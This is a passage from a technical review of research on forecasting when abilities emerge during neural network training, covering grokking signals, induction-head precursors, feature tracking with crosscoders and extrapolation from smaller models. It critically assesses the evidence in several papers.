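A signal can also come from the shape of the loss around the current weights, without identifying a circuit. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) computes a commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training updates matters. Xu updates the weights on one batch of examples, A, and then on another, B, then returns to the starting weights and updates on B and then A. If the gradients were the same everywhere, both orders would lead to the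 same weights. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step sizes, and it grows where the loss surface curves. In Xu's two-layer transformers, which learned arithmetic modulo 97, the defect rose before test accuracy did.

Xu tested the cause in two ways, first by restricting training. Xu took 16 directions from the main directions of weight movement in an earlier run, then, from step 500, multiplied the part of each gradient outside these directions by 1 − s. At s = 0.75, grokking came 20 to 25 per cent later on all four operations. At s = 1, which removed that part entirely, none of 12 runs grokked.

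Motion outside those directions was therefore necessary for grokking, but this is weak evidence about the role of curvature. A network with about 290,000 weights that can move in only 16 directions has almost no freedom, and 16 random directions at full strength also prevented grokking. As evidence that the chosen directions matter, Xu reports that random ones at partial strength changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. This control is weaker than it looks because 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the procedure shrinks nearly all of it evenly. AdamW rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely undoes an even shrinkage. Xu's wording also varies. The summary of the experiments concludes that grokking needs motion along the learned directions, although the procedure left that motion intact and removed the rest.

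In the other test, Xu amplified the curvature that the defect measures, to see whether grokking would come sooner. Every 50 steps, Xu pushed the weights along the direction in which the two orders of updating differ, by 50 to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. All 27 runs still grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200, and random pushes made no difference either. Xu therefore interprets the defect in modular arithmetic as a signature that accompanies the transition, not as a cause that one can manipulate directly.

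*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), a follow-up on two other tasks, complicates this. One task was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the other was counting how deeply parentheses are nested. On the parentheses task, a single push along the commutator direction cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and repeated noise cut it by about 40 per cent. On SCAN, the same kind of push stopped the network from grokking within the training budget, but noise reportedly made it grok 32 per cent sooner.

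The SCAN figure is doubtful because the noisy run grokked at about step 8,500, only 11 per cent sooner than the fastest of the three baseline runs, which took 9,500 to 17,500 steps. In the paper's sweep of learning rates, three ordinary runs at the same learning rate grokked even earlier, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. The result for parentheses is stronger, because with the push the model grokked well before any of the three ordinary runs at the same learning rate, which took 2,900 to 7,500 steps. But noise that did not follow the commutator direction sped up grokking almost as much, so the gain may come from disturbing the weights in general.

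Xu concludes from experiments on all three tasks that grokking requires the gradient outside the learned directions. But networks trained with this part of the gradient projected away still grokked on SCAN, at about step 28,500, and on the parentheses task, at about step 4,500. On these two tasks, that part of the gradient speeds up grokking but isn't necessary for it.

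## Forecasts tested against later events

Intervening in training can show that an ability depends on a mechanism, but predicting whether and when the ability will appear in a new run is a separate problem. The direct test is to record a prediction before the outcome is known and compare it with what happens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, an unreviewed, single-author preprint by Howe, applies this test to induction heads in small transformers. It explains what a forecast needs more fully than the other work on warning signals does.

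### What a forecast has to state

A forecast needs a definition of the event that an observer can apply without seeing the rest of the run. Howe counts induction as acquired when the copy advantage reaches 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. The choice of definition can greatly change the measured lead time. In one run on nested parentheses, Xu recorded a warning at step 200. Test accuracy first reached 95 per cent at step 600, but did not stay at 98 per cent for three consecutive evaluations until step 2,900. The lead time is 400 steps by the first definition and 2,700 by the second.

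A warning rule may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the ability appears does not count, and a run where the ability appears without an alarm is a miss. Any measure of accuracy has to be reported with the lead time, because a rule that only detects the transition as it happens would rank the runs perfectly by when the ability appears but give no advance warning. The forecast should also give a range for when the ability will appear and the probability that the range is right, such as 90 per cent. Readers can check that probability by counting how often the ability appears within the forecast range.

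Howe sorts the runs in which the ability did not appear into three kinds. Some stopped too early, so an alarm in them may be correct. In others, the network learned the wrong structure. In the rest, researchers had set up the run so that the ability could not form.

Howe also requires researchers to choose thresholds on separate runs, with at most 5 per cent false alarms and at least five negative runs in each set. Five is still very few, because a rule that gives a false alarm in 45 per cent of negative runs would have about a one in twenty chance of giving none in five.

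### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings and different seeds, on an artificial language. Each token in the language depends on the one before it, and some stretches repeat later in the sequence. The distance between repeats varies, because if it were fixed, a network could copy from a fixed number of tokens back and would not need induction. Howe's first design had allowed this shortcut.

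Another 15 runs served as negatives. Ten used the same language without repetition, so induction would not have helped, and five used one-layer networks, which cannot form the circuit. None of the 15 learned to copy.

In the other 30 runs, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rule raised an alarm when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15 per cent of the training time up to that point. The rank correlation between the times of the alarm and of copying was 0.977 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 would mean that the runs came in exactly the same order on both.

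Howe compared the precursor with a training-loss threshold chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible. The threshold's rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case its signal came 25 steps late. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only criterion for the comparison, so the precursor did not beat the threshold on the registered test. The paper reports this as a failure of the test's design. The slight improvement in copying that preceded the jump did not predict when the jump would come (rank correlation −0.03).

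Step count is a harder baseline to beat than the loss. All 30 events fell within 1,750 steps of each other, so someone who had seen these runs could have predicted at step 0 that the next run would probably learn to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had required. The precursor narrows the window considerably, but only once the run is about 85 per cent of the way to the event.

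Howe set the width of the window using split-conformal calibration, which measures the forecast's errors on some runs, here seeds 1 to 15, and makes the window wide enough to cover the required share of those errors. With 15 runs and a target of 90 per cent, the width is normally set by the largest error. The resulting window of 300 steps contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. The method's guarantee applies only to new runs that resemble the calibration runs, so the window would need to be tested again under different settings.

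Howe therefore froze the rule, which placed the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it once to new runs in each of two changed set-ups:

| Test | Change | Events inside the window | Rank correlation | Median lead, in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | None | 15 of 15 held-out runs | 0.977 (all 30 runs) | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
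| Second blind test | New table of token probabilities | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 987.5 | 0 of 3 |

Howe registered the predictions by committing them to a public code repository before each set of runs. This is better than no registration, but Howe controls the repository, and an outside registry would have made it harder to drop or adjust a prediction unnoticed. The paper does list the predictions that failed, including several about its own main rule.

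### A language built to cause false alarms

The previous-token score never rose above 0.061 in the ten runs without repetition, because a network can predict this language from the current token alone. Howe had expected the head to form in those runs and cause false alarms. The head has other uses in ordinary text, but here it was useful only for induction, so it gave an unusually reliable warning of induction.

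Howe then built a language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. Two earlier attempts had failed, one because the language was impossible to learn, so a previous-token head did not reduce the loss, and the other because the language was so complex that networks did not develop induction within the training budget. Using the version that worked, Howe trained ten networks that could not acquire induction. The previous-token score passed the threshold in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the original rule gave a false alarm every time.

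Requiring both a high previous-token score and an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation fixed the problem. Howe had specified this combination before the test. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of this language or in the ten runs without repetition. In ten runs that did acquire induction, its alarms came in the same order as the events, a median of 1,900 steps earlier.

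It is unclear why the combined rule times the event so well. If the previous-token head forms as early in the successful runs as in the blocked ones, then mainly the copying signal determines when the combined alarm goes off. But in the first language, early copying carried no information about timing. Howe does not explain the difference, and ten runs in one language are limited evidence that the rule is reliable.

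Across all the experiments, Howe counts 33 negative runs with no false alarm from the combined rule and calls the false-alarm rate "certified". That word is too strong, because the data are compatible with a true rate near 9 per cent. If the rate were 8.7 per cent, the chance of 33 negative runs without a false alarm would be 0.913³³, or about 5 per cent. Even this calculation assumes that later negative runs will resemble the earlier ones. That may not hold, since the original rule had a perfect record in the first language but failed in every blocked run of the second.

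### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The two blind tests barely changed the pace of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the event became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would lengthen a 975-step gap to more than 2,200 steps, about twice the frozen limit of 1,125.

The alarm came at a more stable fraction of the time from the start of training to the event. Across 80 runs, the median was 84.3 per cent and the range was 73.9 to 89.8 per cent. Howe noticed this only after seeing the results, then used it to form a new rule, that the event will come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, the rule predicts the event between steps 5,550 and 6,800, with a central estimate of step 5,950. The rule's limits are essentially the extremes of those 80 runs.

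A third blind test used a learning rate that Howe had not tried before. All five events fell inside the predicted window, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step. Five successes out of five could come from a rule that works only 55 per cent of the time, although these events fell well inside the window.

The new rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, its window is 1,250 steps wide instead of 300. In the original set-up, a typical alarm at about step 5,500 would give a window from about 6,100 to 7,500, only a little narrower than the 1,750 steps that contained all 30 events. So in a familiar set-up the rule is hardly better than counting steps. It is more useful after the settings change, when step counts from earlier runs no longer apply.

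### Predicting from the training settings

Changes of settings can also be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast the arrival of induction heads before training begins, from the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). The number of updates is

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

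Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23 per cent fewer updates, and doubling the context size makes them form after about 35 per cent fewer. In both cases the model sees more tokens before the heads form, because each update contains twice as many. For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, while three seeds of a 50-million-parameter model averaged about 3,200. For batches of 512, the formula gives about 780 and the average was about 810.

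Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 35 models. They trained 29 of them on web text, with up to 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the fit, because converting updates to tokens multiplies both by the batch and context sizes. In a stricter test, they fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The equation explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variance in these seven.

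The equation's prediction for the Pythia models is still somewhat early, even though they were part of the fit. For their batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, it predicts that induction will appear at about step 400. In the public checkpoints that Howe measured, induction appeared between steps 512 and 1,000.

The equation predicts the same arrival time for every seed. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each. If the spreads they report are base-ten logarithms, as the values suggest, the standard deviations were about 2 to 16 per cent of the arrival time, which leaves little for an internal measure to add once the settings are known. But the equation omits the learning rate, which was 0.0005 in all the models they trained. Howe's experiments suggest that changing the learning rate would shift the arrival time considerably, and an internal measure could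 help predict that shift.

In the same paper, Aoyama and colleagues also predict whether induction heads will form at all. They trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred in a sequence and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. When 10 per cent of positions held a recurring token, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30 per cent or more, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. At 10 per cent reliability, they never formed, however often tokens recurred. A forecaster could use this kind of test to rule out the ability before training and so avoid many false alarms.

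### How much warning a rare event allows

Some abilities may arise in a way that makes them hard to forecast. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), another single-author preprint, describes circuit formation as a rare joint event. Suppose a circuit has K parts, each in place with probability p on a given attempt, and the network gains nothing until all are in place at once. If the parts are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability p^K. With p = 0.1 and three parts, that is one attempt in 1,000.

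Such a process has no memory. If the average wait is 1,000 steps, the average remaining wait after 1,000 failed attempts is still 1,000 steps. For an average wait of m steps, the central 90 per cent of waiting times runs from 0.05m to 3m, so the longest is almost 60 times the shortest. No internal measurement could narrow this range, because the network would not be getting any closer to the event. A forecaster could at most give the probability that the event will happen in the next thousand steps.

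Dong tested whether waiting times follow this pattern by training small transformers to predict a token from a combination of earlier ones, with 60 seeds per setting. The spread of the waiting times is described by a shape parameter, which is 1 for a memoryless process and large when every run takes about the same time. It was about 220 in the easiest setting, and 1.2 and 1.3 in the two hardest. So for the same kind of network, the waiting time can be predictable on one version of a task and nearly memoryless on another.

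Dong later found that the networks in the hard settings had solved the task by a shortcut with only two parts instead of the intended three. The result about waiting times still holds, but it does not show how the wait depends on the number of parts. To test this, Dong used a parity task, which has no such shortcut, and gave networks some of the parts in advance by training them in stages. When three parts were missing, circuits with three, four and five parts in total had median waits of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps. The uncertainty on each median is large, but the wait seems to depend on how many parts are missing and hardly at all on how many are already present.

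A progress measure therefore has a limited role. If it shows that only one part is missing rather than three, the expected wait is shorter, and an observer can raise the estimated probability. But the measure would then stay flat until the last parts formed together. Any useful warning comes from parts that form earlier because they help on their own, as the previous-token head does in ordinary text.

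Dong's evidence that real circuits are all-or-nothing comes from ablation. In 32 combinations of Pythia model, checkpoint and ability, removing one necessary head left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. This shows that the finished circuits need all their parts, but not that the parts had to form at the same time during training. A network can build such a circuit one part at a time if each part has some other use.

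In Howe's experiments, the timing of induction after the alarm was more regular than it would be for a memoryless event, which has the same chance of occurring at each step however long the wait has been. Induction occurred 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm in all 15 held-out runs. With a memoryless wait and a median of 975 steps, only about one run in nine would fall in that range.

Dong also used the previous-token score to forecast induction. In five Pythia models, the induction score passed 0.5 at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token score did. With this ratio fixed, Dong predicted the time of induction in six other Pythia models with a median error of 5 per cent. In an OLMo model, the ratio was 1.244. The standard deviation of a memoryless wait is as large as its average, so a ratio between two averages could not predict individual runs to within 5 per cent. If the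 ratio is as accurate as reported, the final step of induction is not memoryless at this scale.

The accuracy may also come partly from the spacing of the checkpoints. By Howe's measurements, both scores were still below 0.5 in Pythia at step 512, so they probably passed 0.5 between that checkpoint and the next, at step 1,000. Dong estimated the crossing points by interpolation. If both crossings fell in that interval, the ratio could not exceed 1.95, and models with similar scores at the two checkpoints would all give similar ratios. The six test models also had the same batch and context sizes as the five original ones, so a step count from any of the five would have been a strong predictor.

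In another experiment, Dong trained models on plain text and later mixed in passages with repeated tokens, which induction heads can exploit. In a 70-million-parameter model that had already trained on plain text for 3,600 steps, induction did not appear during 4,400 further steps with the repeated passages. During those steps, the previous-token head kept strengthening and the validation loss fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, so an observer relying on either measure would have wrongly expected induction to appear. Resetting the attention weights restored the model's capacity to learn induction, and Dong attributes the failure to a shortage of heads that had not yet specialised in other functions.

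### Signals that need no known circuit

The previous-token rule works only because researchers already know how induction heads form. They don't know this for most abilities, so a signal that didn't require such knowledge would be useful much more widely. Howe summarises three earlier attempts to find one. Notsawo and colleagues (2023) use oscillations in a network's loss early in training to predict whether it will grok, but not when. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) report warning signs for four kinds of transition in the spectrum of a matrix derived from the network, but according to Howe they report no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simple predictors. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) track the local learning coefficient, which estimates how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, or roughly how many directions of change leave the loss almost the same. Howe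 calls this use retrospective because it identifies stages of training after they have happened.

Xu proposes a curvature signal, the commutator defect, as an early warning of grokking and reports its lead time for each run. The defect triggers an alarm when it exceeds both ten times its early value and an absolute minimum of 20. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and was never triggered in the twelfth. On nested parentheses, the lead was 200 to 65,000 steps. Xu fits a power law to these results, in which lead time on SCAN grows as time to grokking raised to the power 1.18, and concludes that the warning is most useful in slow runs.

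A simpler explanation for the power law is that the alarm goes off early regardless of when the network groks. The lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, and on SCAN the alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000. If it had come at step 1,000 in every run, the lead would have been 41 per cent of the steps before grokking in a run that grokked at step 1,700, and 99 per cent in one that grokked at step 115,000. Xu's figures for these two runs are 53 and 97 per cent.

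Runs with identical settings and different seeds show how little the alarm step says about the date:

| Task | Learning rate | Alarm step | Grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Parentheses | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Parentheses | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Parentheses | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| Parentheses | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
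| Parentheses | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Parentheses | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

In the last group, the run that grokked latest triggered the earliest alarm. The power law can't correct for this, because using it to calculate the lead time requires the grokking step, which is what the observer is trying to predict.

Xu claims no false positives in six control runs without weight decay. The evidence is that none of the controls grokked, but Xu does not report whether the alarm went off in them. It might have, because in the earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked. That is well past the tenfold threshold, although the alarm also requires curvature to reach an absolute minimum.

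*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures how the network arranges its internal representations. It groups unseen questions by their correct answer and records the numbers the network produces for each question just before its output layer. The measure is the average squared distance between the centres of different groups, divided by the average squared distance of the questions from their own group's centre. It rises when questions with the same answer cluster together. The alarm goes off when the measure reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold that Golwala chose using a separate seed.

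In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, this happened 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy on unseen questions passed 95 per cent, with an average lead of 950 steps and a standard deviation of 250. In all eight runs, the total size of the weights, which researchers have also proposed as a warning signal, changed only after grokking. The lead was 2,900 steps in one run on division and 14,800 in one run on permutations of five objects. In the permutation run, the total size of the weights also changed early, by 12,600 steps.

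The eight runs grokked at an average of 5,100 steps, with a standard deviation of about 470. Adding 950 steps to each alarm therefore gives roughly half the error of always predicting step 5,100. This is a modest improvement, since the constant prediction needs no measurements and is available at the start. All eight runs grokked, so we cannot estimate a false-alarm rate from them. The measure also uses unseen questions and their correct answers, and an observer who has those can compute the test loss. Test loss may also improve before accuracy passes 95 per cent, but Golwala does not include it among the competing signals.

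Howe's experiments on grokking show how such signals can fail on negative runs. Howe used 466 existing runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In some, changes to the training procedure moved the time of grokking by up to a factor of 100. One signal, which came from the spectrum of the network's internal representations and required no labels, gave a lead of 34,200 steps in its first evaluation. When Howe tested it again on new runs, it raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It also responded mainly to the changes in the training procedure, and much less to the approach of grokking.

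On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements to suppress false alarms gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay before grokking, while staying within the 5 per cent limit. When Howe applied it to runs with a changed training procedure, the lead disappeared. The change had disrupted the measurements that helped the forecaster ignore negative runs. A simpler probe of what the network represented still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms where some networks only looked as though they were about to generalise.

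None of the forecasters Howe tried on modular arithmetic stayed within the 5 per cent limit. Some networks that never generalised had built much of the relevant structure, and they appeared further along on these measures than the successful networks had been before their transition.

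## Prospects for forecasting the capabilities of larger models

Howe could forecast induction because researchers already knew the mechanism and could train the network dozens of times. Developers have neither advantage with the abilities they would most like to anticipate in large models, such as deception or writing malicious software. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues describe three routes by which progress measures might still help, depending on how well researchers come to understand large models:

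1. Researchers understand most of what a large model does. They can then repeat the modular-addition analysis and use the parts of each mechanism as progress measures.
2. Researchers fully understand only small models, but recognise fragments of the same mechanisms in large ones. They can then measure those fragments.
3. Researchers find no understandable mechanisms in large models. They then need measures that don't require human understanding, such as the output of automated analysis, or a quantity that works for any task and that they have tested on many small models.

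Nanda and colleagues were unsure whether researchers would ever understand large models that well, or whether all of the models' sophisticated behaviour has an explanation people can follow. They considered partial understanding fairly plausible and called themselves cautiously optimistic.

All three routes assume that large models also build abilities gradually before showing them. Nanda and colleagues offer an argument for this, which they label speculation. The parts of a circuit are often useful only together, so it is unclear why gradient descent would build any of them. Yet a network they trained on random sequences with repeats learned induction, even though a previous-token head could not lower the loss by itself. They suspect that the random starting weights already contain rough versions of many circuits. For example, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens gives some attention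 to the previous one, which makes a weak induction head slightly useful. Growth would then start slowly and accelerate, as it does in the toy network with two weights. If larger circuits form in the same way, a measure of the right parts would rise before the behaviour changes, but at first by very little.

### Understanding large models wholly or in part

Researchers are still far from fully understanding how neural networks work. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

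Applying partial results from small models to larger ones has worked better, mainly for induction. The previous-token head formed before copying in three families of language models, and the equation of Aoyama and colleagues covered Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues also cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who saw attention circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly.

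So far, the order of events in training carries over to larger models, but the numbers do not. Grokking experiments use small datasets, strong weight decay and thousands of passes over the same examples. Barez and colleagues write that current studies have not shown that their quantitative conclusions apply to large-scale pretraining. Attention heads can also change function during training, as Xu found in three models. Barez and colleagues add that induction heads can turn into function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate and come to dominate learning from such examples.

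### Tracking features across checkpoints

The most developed automated measure tracks features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. A network can represent many more concepts than it has numbers at each position, so a single number rarely represents just one concept. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce dictionaries whose entries don't correspond to each other. A crosscoder instead learns a single set of features for all the checkpoints.

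Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders as follows:

1. They ran the same text through every chosen checkpoint and recorded the activations at one middle layer.
2. The crosscoder's encoder multiplied each checkpoint's activation by a separate matrix and added up the results. This gave one list of feature activations, mostly zeros, shared by all checkpoints.
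3. A separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint's activation from the shared list.

In the decoder, every feature i has its own direction dᵢ at each checkpoint θ. Training minimises

Σ_θ ‖a^θ − â^θ‖² + λ Σ_θ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ · ‖dᵢ^θ‖),

where a is the real activation, â the reconstruction, fᵢ the activation of feature i, λ a constant and Ω a function that penalises non-zero values. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, a long direction there only adds to the penalty, so training makes it short. The length ‖dᵢ^θ‖ therefore measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from one checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the feature's length, so longer features were easier to detect.

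The study analysed two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. The largest dictionary for the smaller model had 98,304 features, 128 times the number of dimensions in the activation. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and the majority lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. The onset could be several hundred steps earlier, because Pythia has a gap in its checkpoints before step 1,000.

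The directions of most features also turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000. A researcher who searched for a feature's final direction at step 500 would therefore find almost nothing, even if the model already had an early form of the feature. A crosscoder avoids this by allowing each feature a different direction at each checkpoint.

More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak time, which is too little to predict when a particular feature will peak.

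In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is the expected order, but these features would give poor warning that the model was about to learn to copy. The smaller Pythia models that Howe measured could already copy at step 1,000, and the time at which copying appears depends little on model size. Most of the induction features therefore probably formed after the model could copy, and they may reflect later refinements of that ability.

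Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to a task score by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. One task was choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". Which features contributed most changed during training. Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features disrupted each task they tried, and keeping only a few dozen recovered performance.

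These crosscoders would not yet work as a live monitor. The encoder adds up activations from the whole run, so the last checkpoints help determine which features exist and when they are active at the first checkpoint. Someone monitoring a run at step 3,000 would have to train a crosscoder on the checkpoints so far, which might not contain the feature that matters later, and retrain it as the run continued. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The version Ge and colleagues used also leaves absent features with a small positive length instead of zero, which could hide the small early rise a forecaster needs to see.

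Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured when features affect a model's behaviour rather than when they exist. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint, then divided each effect by the feature's total across checkpoints. In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that describe people had 2 per cent of its total effect at 1 billion training tokens, 68 per cent at 4 billion and 30 per cent at 286 billion.

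Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints after looking for jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of activations, so their analysis is also retrospective. They found that OLMo's activations kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although its accuracy on verb agreement had mostly levelled off at 33 billion. An alarm that responded to any internal change would keep going off during that period, even if the test results stayed the same.

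*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that about 50 long-lived features in two small Pythia models are largely fixed within the first 1 per cent of training, when features form and disappear about 40 times faster than afterwards. If so, monitoring would need to be most frequent during this period, which lasts about 1,400 steps in Pythia.

### A measure that needs no features

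Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms in networks during training, have focused on the local learning coefficient, which requires neither a known circuit nor a dictionary. Barez and colleagues agree with Howe that researchers have so far used it mainly in hindsight.

Later work applied the coefficient to one attention head at a time in a two-layer transformer. Heads of the same type had similar curves, and researchers used the curves to find a previously undocumented circuit that memorises common token sequences, even when other tokens separate their parts. An induction score could not have found this circuit, because it only detects the behaviour it was designed for. But estimating the coefficient for each head takes a lot of compute, and researchers have so far done it only in toy models.

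### Obstacles in a frontier training run

Most abilities of concern have no known circuit. Feature tracking is the best way around this, since it produces a list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. But researchers must still work out which of tens of thousands of features make up, say, the ability to plan a cyberattack. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their contribution to a task averaged over all checkpoints, including those where the model could already do the task, which a forecaster would not yet have. Their tasks were also simple, which they attribute to the limits of the Pythia models, the feature dictionaries and current methods for tracing circuits.

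Researchers also tend to find a mechanism only after a network has the ability, as happened with the key frequencies in modular addition. If smaller models already have an ability, researchers can analyse one of them and apply the result to the next model. They can't do this for an ability that first appears in the largest model. They could try fine-tuning a weaker model (training it further on a particular task) until it acquires the ability. The fine-tuned model might contain a version of the circuit, but fine-tuning could also build a different circuit from the one that pretraining would eventually build in the larger model.

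A developer typically trains one frontier model at a time, so it has no repeated runs on which to calibrate a forecasting rule. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in runs with different seeds, but that some runs differ substantially. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* reports that, on a task that required handling longer inputs, performance improved steadily with model size for some seeds and abruptly for others. It argues that such random variation produces sudden breakthroughs. A forecast based on a single earlier run could therefore be misleading.

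A developer with a single run also cannot count false alarms, because that requires runs in which the model was kept from learning the capability. Researchers have made some such runs for other purposes. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological hazards from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which then did not acquire that knowledge. If a monitor for such knowledge gave a warning while one of these models was training, it would be a false alarm. Comparable runs at frontier scale would be very expensive.

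How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. Biderman and colleagues (2023), who forecast whether a model will memorise a given passage, argued for catching as many cases as possible, because a missed case means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run. For a dangerous ability, a developer might reasonably accept many more false alarms than the 5 per cent that Howe allowed, if an alarm leads to further testing rather than to stopping a large run, which would be much more expensive.

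Finally, developers change the data, architecture and optimiser between models, which can make a calibrated rule fail. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic did not work on handwritten digits, and vice versa. For the digits, Howe fixed this by combining a probe of what the network represented with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that networks could generalise. Under the changed training procedure, this rule still gave 12,400 steps of warning, 53 per cent of the delay before grokking, and missed no runs. It was more robust because its limits came from knowledge of the mechanism, but researchers don't know the mechanism behind most abilities in large models.

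### Forecasting from smaller models without circuits

Other researchers forecast abilities from the performance of smaller models, without examining their internals. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smoother scores, but Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother score is a poor guide to the one people care about, such as whether a program passes its tests. They instead measure that score at a finer resolution.

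Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two of them pass, or until it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. To predict larger models, they extend the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues used for one token to the whole answer, assuming that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. The probability of a right answer is then

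P = exp(−cN^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to small models. In this formula, −ln P shrinks by the same factor each time the model grows by the same factor. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one with 0.4 billion once in 1,000:

| Parameters | −ln P | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
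| 0.1 billion | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 6.4 billion | 2.5 | 8.3% |
| 25.6 billion | 1.5 | 22% |

A test that took one answer to each of 500 questions would probably give the two smallest models a score of zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in larger models. PassUntil detects the difference between the two smallest models, and the formula uses it to forecast how larger ones will perform.

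Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the smaller models to predict the largest one's performance on a code-writing benchmark, with a deviation of only 0.05 per cent. The extrapolation was short, however, since the largest model has only about 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the training computation. The method also doesn't work where guessing can succeed. On a question with four options, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement.

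On some tasks, performance improved faster with size than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They rule out the explanation that these tasks have more steps. If each step followed its own power law, a plot of ln(−ln P) against ln N could only curve upwards for a given question, but the observed curves bend downwards. They suggest that the model contains several circuits for the same task and that better ones take over as it grows, though their evidence is indirect. If they are right, forecasts from performance alone would fail when a better circuit takes over, and measuring the circuits would be most useful in those cases.

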